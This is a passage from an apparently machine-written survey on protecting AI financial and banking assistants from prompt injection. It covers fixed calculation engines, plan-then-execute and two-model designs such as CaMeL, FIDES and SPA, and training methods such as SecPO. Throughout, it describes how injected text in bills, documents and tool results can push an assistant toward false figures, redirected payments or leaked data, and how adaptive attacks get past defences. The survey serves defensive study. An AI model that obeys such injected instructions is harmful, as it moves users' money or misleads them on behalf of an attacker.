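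For stronger systems, a calculator often does not solve the main problem. In *MBABench-2.0*, Poeltl, Yen and colleagues (2026) asked AI agents to build financial spreadsheets from scratch, and found that most numerical errors came from misread instructions or poor professional judgement. One agent, for example, paid employees a full month's salary twice a month, an error that correct arithmetic would not prevent. *FinHopper* (2026) attributed 38 per cent of failures on multi-step financial questions to faulty planning and 31 per cent to misuse of tools.

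A deterministic engine still has one advantage in accuracy, because developers can establish in advance what it will return. They cannot do this for a model's next answer, even if the model has answered 217 out of 220 questions correctly. In Mohsenvand's test, GPT-6.1 Sol's three wrong answers had the same form as its correct ones, so a user could not have identified them by appearance.

### The argument from security

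A model that never makes an arithmetic mistake can still follow an injected instruction to use a different formula. The case for separate calculation as a defence therefore doesn't depend on how often models get sums wrong. It has three premises:

1. Injected text can affect the system only by changing what the model outputs.
2. Nothing the model outputs can change the engine's formulas or stored rates.
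3. The engine's result depends only on its formulas, its stored rates and the values in the tool call.

It follows that, for any given set of values in the call, injected text cannot change the result.

In the deposit example, this protects some parts of the answer but not others:

| Part of the answer | What determines it | Can injected text change it? |
|---|---|---|
| The compound-interest formula | The bank's code | No |
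| The 7 per cent rate for this deposit | The bank's rate table | No |
| The arithmetic | The bank's code | No |
| Quarterly compounding | The bank's code or the model's plan | Only if the model decides it |
| The amount and the term | The model's extraction | Yes |
| The wording of the reply | The model | Yes |

Suppose the customer has uploaded a document containing a hidden instruction to use a higher rate. If the model does the calculation itself, it might follow that instruction, as models often did in the tests on compliance documents. If instead the calculation function accepts only the amount and the term and finds the rate itself, the model has no way to enter the false rate. As long as the amount and term are correct, the function returns 107,185.90 whatever the document contains.

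The rate would lose this protection if the function took it from the model, as the car-loan function did. CIFQA's planning model also determines how often interest is compounded, so the "quarterly" in the example is safe only if the bank's code fixes it for that type of deposit.

Within its limits, the argument for keeping calculation outside the model is strong. An attacker can keep rewording an injection until a filter misses it, but rewording can't change a formula that the model has no way to edit. Developers can also test the calculation engine like any other software before a customer uses it, and an auditor can later rerun the same values to check that the results match the bank's records.

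The premises can fail in ordinary ways. The first fails if an attacker breaks into the bank's systems and edits the rate table directly. The second fails if another model fills the rate table from emails or documents, because an injection in one of them can change the stored rate. The third fails if the engine fetches an exchange rate from a website while it is running, because whoever controls that website controls part of the calculation.

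The arithmetic can still happen inside a neural network. Mohsenvand's system, Sketchpad, trains a small language model to do column arithmetic. At each step, the model receives only a symbol for the operation and an image of three cells from a grid, with no access to the conversation or its own earlier steps. Mohsenvand checked all 2,446 possible views, and a proof extends the result to calculations of any length, provided that the surrounding code works correctly. Mohsenvand presents this as a guarantee of accuracy, but restricting the model's input in this way should also keep injected sentences out of the arithmetic.

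### Fixed functions and programs written on the spot

The second premise rules out the program-aided design. When a model writes a new program for each question, the formula is part of its output, so injected text can influence it. Running the program in a deterministic interpreter doesn't help, because the interpreter will run an altered formula just as reliably as the correct one. Protection against injection requires the formula to be in place before the model reads any untrusted content.

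Ko, Yeh and Lin (2026), in *VerifiQuant*, compare the two approaches, although they don't test attacks. Their system has a library of "contracts", each containing a financial formula as code, its required inputs and the conditions under which it applies. The model selects a contract and fills in the values. Software then checks the values and runs the contract's code. In the loan contract, for instance, 6 per cent must be entered as 0.06, and the calculation stops if the model enters 6.

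A language model wrote this library too, in three calls for each family of formulas, and automatic checks screened the results. The security argument still holds if nobody could have planted instructions in the material the model used to write the code, and if nobody can change the code through a customer's question or document.

On 250 well-posed questions, the fixed contracts did not improve accuracy. VerifiQuant answered 81.2 per cent correctly, compared with 96.8 per cent for a program-aided model that saw the same contracts but wrote its own code. The two gave wrong numbers at similar rates, 2.8 and 2.4 per cent, but VerifiQuant declined to answer far more often.

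VerifiQuant did better than the program-aided model on 80 questions that the researchers had altered so that a plain number would be the wrong response. Some lacked a necessary input, and others contained an impossible value. The program-aided model still gave a number in 48.8 per cent of cases, or 27.5 per cent when its prompt included a description of the checks. VerifiQuant did so in 10.4 per cent. It stopped on one question with an implausible earlier share price, for which both program-aided versions reported a weekly gain of 6,500 per cent.

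This improvement came from checking the question in stages, not from the fixed code. Ko and colleagues also built a version that went through the same stages and read the contracts' rules, but wrote its own programs. It gave an unjustified number in 8.8 per cent of cases, which is statistically indistinguishable from VerifiQuant's rate. The fixed code did increase the share of well-posed questions answered. VerifiQuant answered 84.0 per cent of them and the program-writing version 74.8 per cent, mainly because some of the programs that version wrote failed to run.

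These results don't show how much protection fixed code gives against an attacker, because nobody was trying to influence the programs. Fixed code also limits which questions a system can answer. When Ko and colleagues removed the relevant formulas from the library, VerifiQuant answered only 7.0 per cent of 199 questions correctly, while the program-aided model answered 95.0 per cent. A bank could let the model write a program whenever the library has no suitable formula. The system would then answer more questions, but it would lose the protection of fixed code on those questions.

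VerifiQuant also has a repair process that can change a contract's calculation when a question leaves an important convention unclear. Before accepting a change, the software tests its effect on five sets of sample values. In a trial of 879 faulty changes, it rejected 97.7 per cent and accepted the other 20. Ko and colleagues explicitly assume that nobody is designing changes to pass the samples. If an attacker could influence the proposed repairs, the second premise would be only as reliable as this test.

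Developers must also ensure that the assistant uses the engine. If only the prompt tells the model to call the calculator, injected text might lead it to skip the call and invent a figure. Kumar and Tanniru (2026), in *Beyond LLM Wrappers*, argue that software must enforce the division of work because prompts alone are not enough. They work for Finteract AI, which has deployed a financial assistant with three "engines": a database of linked business records, a solver for calculations and payment schedules, and a group of language-model agents. If a company asks which suppliers to pay while keeping 100,000 aside for wages, the model interprets the request and the solver produces the schedule.

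Their evidence comes from 15 customer deployments over about 11 months. With an early design that used a single model, between 36 and 43 of 500 recommendations contained a claim that the company's records did not support, such as a nonexistent invoice. With the later design, the figure was 4 or 5 in 500. Kumar and Tanniru acknowledge that these are observations, not a controlled experiment. The company had also improved its data and templates, and it had chosen customers whose records were relatively well organised. The later design also added checks on the model's claims, so we can't tell from the figures how much the solver contributed. The figures cover accidental errors, not errors caused by an attacker.

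### A trading system with an invariant core

Trading systems often lack this separation. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) examined the released code of seven academic trading systems based on language models. None used code outside the model to enforce limits on losses or position size. One paper described a risk agent and a rule for selling falling shares, but its published code contained neither.

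Feng, Lau and colleagues (2026) make the security argument in *Governed Self-Evolution for Autonomous Investing*. Their system, Steward, uses nine language-model agents to trade American shares. It can revise some of its own prompts every three months, so injected text that affected one decision could in principle have a lasting influence. The researchers therefore created an "invariant core" that the agents cannot edit. It contains the arithmetic for orders, the rules that block trades, and the prompts of two agents responsible for discipline.

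The format of a proposed revision protects the two agents' prompts. Each proposal must name the agent whose prompt it would change, and the list of permitted names excludes those two. A proposal to edit either prompt is therefore invalid, however persuasive its reasoning. The arithmetic and trading rules are in ordinary code, which proposals cannot change.

An agent called the Portfolio Manager suggests a share and the percentage of the portfolio to put into it. Code then calculates the order, using the suggested percentage as one of two limits. The other limit keeps the loss to about 0.5 per cent of the portfolio if the share falls to a preset selling price. For example, with a portfolio of $100,000, a share price of $50 and a selling price of $46, the permitted loss is $500 and each share would lose $4, so the code allows at most 125 shares, costing $6,250. Even if the model suggested 20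 per cent of the portfolio, or 400 shares, the order would be for 125. Text that led the model to suggest a higher percentage would not change the order, although the model can influence the selling price, which the code uses in the calculation.

Feng and colleagues tested Steward with injected text, using recorded inputs from ten mornings. They wrote three kinds of attack: a direct command to put 45 per cent of the portfolio into one holding, a plausible false headline, and a claim that the usual trading rules no longer applied. The agent that reads the news left the injected item out of its structured report in all 20 trials. The researchers then bypassed that agent and gave the text directly to the Portfolio Manager in 30 trials. It followed none of the attacks, and in 23 of the trials it identified the text as injected and refused it.

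This is encouraging evidence about the models but little evidence about the core, because no model followed an attack and so no malicious order reached the code that was supposed to contain it. Feng and colleagues explain that the software would have rejected a 45 per cent holding, since the format allows no more than 20 per cent, but this follows from the design and was not a test result. The attacks also tried to change what Steward bought, and none tried to change how it calculated an order. Thirty trials are too few to rule out occasional failures. Even if the trials were independent, the attacks' true success rate could be nearly 10 per cent. The small wallet test described earlier was more informative about containment, because both models proposed a deposit to a fake service and a list outside the models blocked it.

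Feng and colleagues tested the core without a language model, using share prices from 2015 to 2026. They simulated 50 portfolios that bought shares at random each week, with and without the core's rules. The rules reduced the largest fall from a peak in every portfolio, cutting the median from 37 to 28 per cent. Typical annual growth also fell, from 17 to 14 per cent. Fixed rules can therefore limit losses even when shares are chosen without skill. But an attacker could do more damage than random choice by looking for the worst trade that the rules still allow.

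## The case for fixing the assistant's actions before it reads untrusted text

Fixed code protects a formula because programmers finish the code before the model reads any untrusted text. Developers can protect an assistant's actions in the same way, by deciding which tools it will call before the model that chooses them reads any untrusted text. Keeping arithmetic in a separate engine is a narrow instance of this approach. It fixes how the bank calculates the cost of paying off a car loan, but not whether the assistant then makes a payment, or to whom.

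*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the general rule that once an assistant has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings. The rule covers replies as well as tool calls, because a reply can leak secrets through a link, as Copilot's did in the EchoLeak attack.

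The rule makes sense if developers assume, as David C advises, that anyone who can supply text to a model may be able to use its tools. Software outside the model then has to remove harmful abilities from any model that has read untrusted text, so that an attacker who persuades the model still can't cause the harmful action.

Fixing an assistant's actions before it reads untrusted text makes it less general. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that a general-purpose assistant can offer reliable guarantees while it depends on today's kind of language model, so they ask what useful work a restricted assistant can do.

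### Six ways to restrict an assistant

They describe six designs, which they call patterns. Developers can combine them.

| Pattern | How the assistant works | What an attacker's text can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model matches a request to one of a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing, if the text is in the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model chooses all its tool calls first, then software runs them | Values that pass between tools, and the wording of messages |
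| Map-reduce | An isolated model reads each document and returns a tightly limited answer, and a later step combines the answers | The answer for that one document |
| Two models | One model plans and calls tools, and another reads untrusted text without any tools | The values that the reading model extracts |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a complete program before software runs it on untrusted data | Values, and which of the program's existing branches runs |
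| Context minimisation | Software deletes the user's request before the model writes the reply | The action chosen from the request, but not the reply |

The action selector is the strictest design. A bank's version might offer three actions: showing a balance, opening the page for blocking a card, and sending a link to the latest statement. The model would only match the customer's words to one of these actions. An injection in a payment description, like the one the testers sent to Bunq's assistant, could not affect the model, because it would never read the description. But the assistant could do little more than a menu that accepts ordinary sentences.

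Map-reduce suits tasks that involve many documents. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate, isolated model reads each file and can answer only yes or no to whether it is an invoice. An attacker can get a malicious file counted as an invoice, which a convincing fake invoice would have achieved anyway, but the file can't affect how the assistant treats the others.

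Context minimisation deals mainly with direct injection. In Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example, a customer asks a chatbot for the price of a new car and adds text meant to extract a large discount. The system turns the request into a database query, then deletes the request before a model writes up the result, so the discount text is no longer there to influence the quote.

Plan-then-execute lets an assistant do more ordinary work. For example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss, John Doe. Before opening the calendar, the model commits to two steps: read today's entries, then send an email to John Doe's address. An injection in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, because the model has already set the steps and the recipient from the user's request. It can still change the email's contents, which come from the calendar.

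The protection depends on how much the plan specifies. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits in advance to two harmless-looking commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Injected text could still redirect those commands to sensitive files and a public network drive. The schedule example is safer because its plan fixes the recipient as well as the tool. For the car loan, a plan to search the documents, compute the settlement and report the figure would prevent the finance company's letter from adding a payment, but the letter could still supply a false balance.

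### One model plans and another reads

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) describes the two-model pattern he devised in April 2023. A privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, so an injection that takes it over can't send an email or move money.

Ordinary software connects the two models. When the quarantined model extracts an email address from a document, the software stores the address under a name and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model can then request an email to "the address in variable 1", and the software fills in the real address when it makes the call. As with a parameterised query, nothing in the stored value can become part of the command.

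The placeholder keeps the command intact, but it doesn't guarantee that the value is right. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind, illustrates this gap with an example that Willison reproduces. A user asks an assistant to send Bob the document he requested at their last meeting, and says that Bob's address and the document's name are in the meeting notes. The quarantined model has to read the notes, and if an attacker has written in them, the model may return the attacker's address instead of Bob's. The assistant then sends the document to the wrong person, although its control flow is unchanged.

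### A bill payment in CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning", to close that gap. It keeps the two models, has the privileged one write a program, and adds a record of where every value came from.

In one of AgentDojo's banking tasks, described in *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the assistant to pay the bill in a file named bill-december-2023.txt. Suppose the bill is for £98.70 and gives an electricity company's account number.

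The privileged model receives the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the file. From these alone it writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. Simplified, the program is:

```
bill    = read_file("bill-december-2023.txt")
account = ask_quarantined_model("Find the payee's account", bill)
amount  = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount due", bill)
send_money(recipient=account, amount=amount)
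```

An interpreter then runs the program line by line. It opens the file, stores the text and passes it to the quarantined model, which returns an account number and an amount in the formats the program requires. Neither the text nor the two values reach the privileged model.

While it runs the program, the interpreter keeps track of provenance, a record of where each value came from and who could have written it. CaMeL's labels can also record who may read a value. Reduced to trusted and untrusted, they look like this:

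| Value | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| The file's name | The customer's request | Trusted |
| The text of the bill | The file | Untrusted |
| The payee's account | The quarantined model's reading of the bill | Untrusted |
| £98.70 | The quarantined model's reading of the bill | Untrusted |

Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy for that tool. Reading a file might always be allowed. Sending money might require the customer's approval unless the customer has paid the recipient before. A payment to the electricity company would then go through without approval if the company is among the customer's saved payees.

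Suppose an attacker has added a line to the bill ordering a second payment. The privileged model never reads the line, and the program contains only one payment, so no second payment is made. If the line instead leads the quarantined model to return the attacker's account number, the interpreter stops because the recipient is untrusted and unfamiliar. It also stops if the attacker forges the whole bill and includes no instruction.

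CaMeL can establish only that the account number came from the file, not whether the bill is forged, so an honest bill from a new supplier triggers the same request for approval. The policy also has to cover everything that matters. If it checks the recipient but not the amount, a false amount on a bill from a familiar company passes.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define the core guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the user's request and other trusted information determine every path the program can take. Untrusted data can still affect which of those paths it takes. If the program pays bills under £100 immediately and asks the user about larger ones, someone who can alter the amount can control whether the assistant asks. The guarantee covers one assistant, and it can fail when that assistant passes on text that another assistant treats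 as instructions.

Debenedetti and colleagues do not regard prompt injection as solved. In the passage Willison quotes, they say that somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date, and that frequent requests for approval tire users. In *Operationalizing CaMeL*, Tallam and Miller (2025) add that the design assumes the user's own request is honest, so it does not protect a customer who has been tricked into pasting in a malicious prompt. They also note that it checks what goes into tools but not the assistant's final answer to the user.

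### Labels in FIDES and SPA

CaMeL's labels belong to an older field of computer security, information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and restricts where labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it in FIDES, a system from Microsoft. Each value has an integrity label, which is trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and a confidentiality label, which lists the people who may read it. When a value z depends on x and y, its label combines theirs:

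label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

For integrity, T ⊔ U = U, so the result is untrusted if either input is. For confidentiality, only people who may read both inputs may read the result.

Under this rule, the car loan settlement figure of £8,039.45 is untrusted, even though the bank's own code calculated it outside the model. The settlement function took the number of days from the customer's question, which is trusted, but it took the balance and rate from the finance company's letter, which is not. The label stays with the figure so that the next software to receive it can identify it as untrusted. Bankr's system had no such record when it accepted Grok's reply as an order.

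The planning model in FIDES works one step at a time, as an ordinary assistant does, and doesn't need a complete program in advance. The software hides each untrusted result behind a variable name. The model can open a variable if it needs the contents, but from then on the whole conversation counts as untrusted, and the software blocks any consequential call the model makes. A policy can also set different rules for different parts of a call. For example, it might require the recipient of a message to be trusted but allow the text to come from a web page.

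Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. Against a basic assistant without label checks, 152 injections succeeded, not counting cases that the benchmark misjudged. With the checks on, none succeeded. Hiding text in variables was not enough by itself. FIDES without the checks still allowed 21 injections, because the model could open a variable and carry on as normal.

The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. A bank would have no list of attacks to work from, so it would have to work out for itself which fields a stranger can write in. If it wrongly marked a field as trusted, the defence would not cover that field.

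*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) combines labels with a complete plan and checks the plan before any tool runs. The model writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step: retrieve a stored result, call a tool, consult a quarantined model, display something, choose between branches, and repeat. The language has no arithmetic, so any calculation has to come from a tool or the quarantined model. The quarantined model is less reliable, so a developer who wants reliable figures has to supply something like a deterministic engine.

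Software then works through the plan and calculates the label that each value will have. If a branch depends on an untrusted value, the software treats every step inside the branch as untrusted, which stops an attacker from steering the assistant towards a payment that the plan already contains. If any call would break a policy, SPA abandons the request. The model gets no explanation and no second attempt, because it could otherwise keep revising a bad plan until it passed.

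Girrens and Wang focus on assistants with memory. In their example, a user asks on Monday for the details of an invoice from a company called Acme, and on Tuesday asks the assistant to pay "the invoice we discussed yesterday". An attacker has put a false account number in the invoice. SPA stores the invoice with its labels, and on Tuesday the planning model receives only a description of what is in storage. The account number is still labelled untrusted, so a policy that requires a trusted payee blocks the payment.

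### Letting only numbers and fixed choices across

Hiding everything from the planning model is often too strict. For example, an assistant can't plan how to repair a fault in a program without learning where the fault is. *Better Privilege Separation for Agents by Restricting Data Types* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting the quarantined model pass on only whole numbers, decimal numbers, yes-or-no answers, and choices from a list the developer has written. None of these can contain a sentence, so they can't carry an instruction.

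They built three assistants with this restriction and compared each with an unrestricted version.

| Assistant | What crosses from the untrusted text | Utility, unrestricted → restricted | Attack success rate, unrestricted → restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | Two scores for each customer review | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Arranging meetings | Proposed time slots | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
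| Fixing software faults | The number of a file and some line numbers | 49.7% → 14.6% | 94.3% → 0% |

The restriction did no measurable harm when the assistant needed only a few numbers or time slots. The meeting scheduler, for example, could choose a time without reading the rest of the other person's email. But fault reports explain in prose what is going wrong and what should happen instead, and a line number leaves all of that out.

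Many financial tasks look more like scheduling than like repairing software. A settlement calculation, for example, needs only three numbers. A complaint or an unusual contract clause would fit the restriction badly. The restriction also doesn't detect false numbers. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an adversary could flood a social media site with negative posts about a share to mislead a trading assistant that follows the site. Their shopping assistant has a similar weakness because it relies on the median review score, which is safe only while most reviews are honest.

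FIDES can include a value's type in its label. Suppose a user asks the assistant to check three emails and create a calendar entry if one of them requests a meeting. The planning model needs only a yes or no on whether there is a request, which the quarantined model can supply. A policy can then permit the calendar entry because an attacker who controls only that answer controls very little. This is reasonable for a calendar entry, but if a yes releases a payment, controlling that answer may be enough for an attacker.

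### What the restrictions cost

All of these designs can block legitimate tasks as well as attacks. Tallam and Miller cite a 67 per cent completion rate for CaMeL on AgentDojo, a figure from the early version of the CaMeL paper in spring 2025. *SecureClaw* (2026) includes a rerun with an adapted copy of CaMeL's released code, in which none of 629 attacks succeeded but the assistant completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks (30 per cent). The gap between the two rates is a reason not to treat either as CaMeL's fixed completion rate, since such results depend on the model and on how well the adapted code suits the benchmark.

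Comparisons with and without the restrictions are more informative:

| Design | Test | Utility without the restriction | Utility with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | AgentDojo banking tasks, GPT-4o | 98.8%, for a basic assistant | 52.5% |
| SPA | All AgentDojo tasks, GPT-5.4 nano | 53.0%, with advance plans but no label checks | 29.0% |
| CaMeL | Multi-step professional tasks, average of five models | – | 21.6 percentage points lower |

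Peters-Gill and colleagues measured the 21.6-point fall on AssetOpsBench, in which one assistant delegates work to four others, with CaMeL applied to each separately. For the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, the average fall was 13.4 points. Better models cope better with having to write a program that handles a tool's output before they have seen any. Developers must also document the exact format of every result in advance.

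That improvement has a limit. Better models lose less to mistakes with variables and programs, but they can't avoid the refusals that the designers intended unless they find another route to the goal. Peters-Gill and colleagues ran CaMeL without any policies on values, so their figures leave out losses from these refusals. A bank that checked payees would have to add those losses.

The refusals are concentrated in banking tasks. Costa and colleagues classed 43.8 per cent of AgentDojo's banking tasks as data-dependent, meaning that the right next step depends on what the assistant reads. The share was 5 per cent for workspace tasks, which involve email and calendars. Many banking tasks ask the assistant to open a file and follow the instructions in it, but opening the file makes the later payment untrusted. Unless the file's contents are known in advance, a legitimate task of this kind looks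 the same as an attack. Girrens and Wang found the same conflict in SPA, where the label checks stopped about 53 per cent of runs, typically because a plan passed outside data to a tool that required more trustworthy data.

In SPA's results, 4 of 949 attacks succeeded against advance plans alone, all of them in banking. Adding the label checks stopped those four but lowered utility by 24 percentage points. That looks like a poor tradeoff on this benchmark, though most of the benchmark's attacks try to give the assistant new instructions, which an advance plan already defeats, and few just substitute a false account number. A bank may also care more about one successful attack than about many failed tasks, since a customer can complete a refused payment by hand but may never recover a stolen one.

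Newer models make the benefit harder to measure. In Peters-Gill and colleagues' tests on a version of AgentDojo for several assistants, GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5 per cent. They caution that, in other tests, stronger attacks adapted to the model have succeeded against every leading model. Protection that doesn't depend on which attacks the benchmark contains is a stronger reason to fix actions in advance than the measured drop in successful attacks.

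Planning in advance is much harder when an assistant operates a computer through its screen, because the model has to anticipate the possible screens before it has seen any. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), plans for such tasks averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for AgentDojo tasks. About 40 per cent of the branch conditions depended on what the assistant would observe.

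CaMeL also makes an assistant slower and more expensive to run. Tallam and Miller estimate, from typical response times rather than measured token bills, that a second model roughly doubles the number of model calls and that reading ten emails separately could take more than ten seconds. They suggest reusing plans for common requests and extracting values from structured files with ordinary code. The quarantined model can also be smaller and cheaper than the planning model, as Willison points out, and could run on the user's own device.

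### Approval fatigue and adoption

A system can ask the user about a doubtful payment instead of refusing it. This recovers some usefulness, but people who face constant requests start to approve them without reading them. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing message when jet-lagged.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier studies measured the drawbacks of restricting an assistant unfairly. Those studies compared a restricted assistant that never asked for help with an unrestricted one that acted freely. Real products that can do damage usually ask before they act, so it is fairer to compare how often each design has to interrupt someone.

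The researchers counted the approvals each assistant needed on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini. An assistant that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals on average across the tasks it completed. Adding labels, so that it asked only when a call broke a policy, reduced this to 32.4 without lowering utility, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. With no approvals, the first assistant could complete 24.3 per cent of tasks, FIDES 50.1 per cent and Prudentia, the researchers' own system, 59.1 per cent. Prudentia tells the planning model about the labels and policies so that it can look for a way to do the task that complies with them.

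An assistant that uses labels is therefore more independent than one that asks for approval of every action, but less useful than one that never asks. Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve honest actions and stop malicious ones. Fewer requests should make that assumption more realistic, but they didn't test it on people.

Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document, so an email containing ten tasks needs one approval instead of ten. The risk is that a user who vouches for a bill also vouches for any lines they overlooked. For payments, a request that shows the account number and the file that number came from would give the user something specific to check. Tallam and Miller suggest matching the checks to the risk, with unrestricted access to harmless information, a light confirmation for changes within the user's own files, and full checks for bank transfers.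 They did not test this scheme on CaMeL.

There is little evidence of adoption. In February 2026, Kolluri and colleagues described OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's computer-use tool and GitHub Copilot as relying on human confirmation before consequential actions. Copilot's chat assistant in Visual Studio Code, for example, could read without permission but had to ask before using other tools. Microsoft has published code and a tutorial for FIDES, so developers can try the approach. The results for CaMeL, FIDES and SPA come from benchmarks rather than real deployments.

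## The case for making the model resist injected instructions

Fixed plans and label checks protect an assistant by blocking some of its actions, and in banking they block many legitimate ones. The alternative is to train the model to ignore instructions in untrusted content and leave the assistant free to act. If this works well enough, developers can keep a general-purpose assistant.

The approach suits tasks in which the next step depends on what the assistant finds. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe one from the AgentDyn benchmark. The user asks the assistant to check the rating of the shoes they bought that day and, if it is below 4.0, to buy a different pair for no more than $100. The assistant finds a rating of 3.2, searches the shop and buys a pair rated 4.4 for $80.49. A strict label check would flag this purchase because untrusted listings determined whether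 to buy and what to buy. A model that resists injection can use the listings while ignoring any commands in them.

A resistant model also needs little work from the bank, which doesn't have to write policies for every tool or document the format of every result. It can also protect advice and summaries, which most limits on tool calls don't cover. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, an assistant diagnosing a patient reads an injected instruction to give a wrong diagnosis that sounds plausible. The attack doesn't need a forbidden tool call, so a list of approved payees or actions would not catch it. One trained model gave the wrong diagnosis, but a better-trained one gave the right one.

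### An order of precedence among instructions

In 2024 Wallace and colleagues proposed training models to rank instructions by the role they arrive in, with system first, then user, then tool. They called this the instruction hierarchy. OpenAI later added a developer role between system and user.

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule formally. Let B₀ be the set of all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that satisfy the instructions of role i, starting with the highest role. Then

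Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if at least one reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁.

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. Similarly, if the bank's instructions say that settlement figures may come only from the bank's own function, the model should ignore an instruction in the finance company's letter to give a different figure.

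The rule covers only conflicting instructions. Read literally, it would let the assistant follow an instruction in the letter to reply in rhyme, as long as neither the bank nor the customer had asked for anything incompatible with rhyme. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate and harder goal than ignoring injected text altogether, because an instruction can fit the user's task without having the user's authority, and they regard it as an open problem.

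To teach the rule, Guo and colleagues built exercises with an easy high-priority instruction, such as including a certain word or keeping a PIN secret. An attacking model writes a conflicting lower-priority message, and the model in training earns a reward if a short program finds that its reply obeys the high-priority instruction. Some exercises contain harmless requests that look forbidden, and refusing them counts as a failure, so the model can't succeed by refusing everything.

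They trained GPT-5 Mini this way. Across 16 benchmarks, the average share of conflicts it handled correctly rose from 84.1 to 94.1 per cent. Against people who adapted their attacks to the model, the share rose from 63.8 to 88.2 per cent, so about one attack in eight still worked. Scores on science and mathematics tests barely changed. The model's win rate in ordinary chat against an older OpenAI model fell from 71 to 66 per cent, and a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40.

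Most of these benchmarks test direct injection, where a user's instructions conflict with those of the system or the developer. The evidence on injections in tool results is more limited. The trained model got the top score on an internal test of these injections, but the test used a fixed set of attacks.

### Training on stronger attacks

Meta-SecAlign, published in 2025, trains a model specifically to resist indirect injection. Each training example pairs an ordinary request with some data, and an unrelated request is inserted into the data. For example, the user asks for a program that lists prime numbers, the data gives the range, and the inserted text asks for an anagram. The training makes the model more likely to produce the reply that answers the user and less likely to produce the one that answers the inserted text.

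Such training can damage a model's other abilities, so Meta-SecAlign also penalises the model for moving too far from its original behaviour. Chen and colleagues identify a flaw in that penalty. In a simplified but equivalent form, training maximises

reward − β × KL(trained model's replies to the injected text ‖ reference replies),

where KL measures how much two sets of reply probabilities differ and β sets the weight of the penalty. Meta-SecAlign takes its reference replies from the original model reading the injected text. But the original model often obeys injections, so the penalty pulls the trained model back towards obeying them.

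SecPO, short for "secure preference optimization", gets its reference replies by running the original model on the same text without the injection. The researchers have the clean text because they inserted the injection themselves. The penalty now pulls the model towards the ideal behaviour of answering as though the injection were not there.

Chen and colleagues also trained against stronger attacks, a method called adversarial training. While training a small Llama model, they had an attacking model try up to 240 versions of each injection on it, and they trained on the most effective version. They then reused the resulting examples, about 19,000, to train the larger Qwen3.6-27B, whose results are in the table.

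| Test | Original model | Meta-SecAlign | SecPO with stronger attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, AgentDojo, fixed attacks | 26.9% | 2.2% | 0.0% |
| Attack success rate, AgentDojo, up to 800 adaptive attempts per case | 81.3% | 78.8% | 8.8% |
| Attack success rate, DTaP (1,838 varied cases) | 50.8% | 45.9% | 7.6% |
| Utility, AgentDojo | 89.7% | 87.6% | 90.7% |
| Utility, AgentDyn | 71.7% | 76.7% | 71.7% |

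Meta-SecAlign looks almost as good as SecPO on the fixed attacks, but it is barely better than the original model against an attacker who can revise the text and try again. SecPO's attack success rate of 8.8 per cent is a large improvement, but it is based on 7 successes in 80 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 4 to 17 per cent. All the AgentDojo runs, including those of the original model, also used a simple prompt-based defence that repeats the user's request.

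In a test of general instruction-following, adaptive attacks succeeded in 93.7 per cent of cases against Meta-SecAlign's version of Qwen. The stronger training attacks reduced the success rate to 60.9 per cent, and SecPO's new reference reduced it further, to 13.3 per cent.

Two other results are relevant to financial work. In 481 DTaP cases, the injected request was close in subject to the user's own, as in the diagnosis example. Attacks succeeded in 12.3 per cent of these cases with SecPO and 55.1 per cent with Meta-SecAlign. A request to misstate a settlement figure would be an attack of this kind. SecPO's protection also carried over to images, which banks often handle as scanned and photographed bills, although its training used only text. None of the attacks hidden in images succeeded against SecPO within 1,600 attempts, while success rates against Meta-SecAlign ranged from 77 to 100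 per cent.

The method still needs the application to put untrusted text in a separate role, so the bank must know which fields strangers can write in, as it must with FIDES. Chen and colleagues ran Qwen with its written reasoning switched off and left reasoning models to later work.

Many of the attacks that still succeeded presented the attacker's action as a necessary step in the user's task. In 75 of the 140 successful DTaP attacks, the assistant also completed the user's task, so the user might not have noticed anything wrong. Chen and colleagues also expect attackers to turn to information injection, and training a model to ignore commands does not address that.

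### Filtering text before the model reads it

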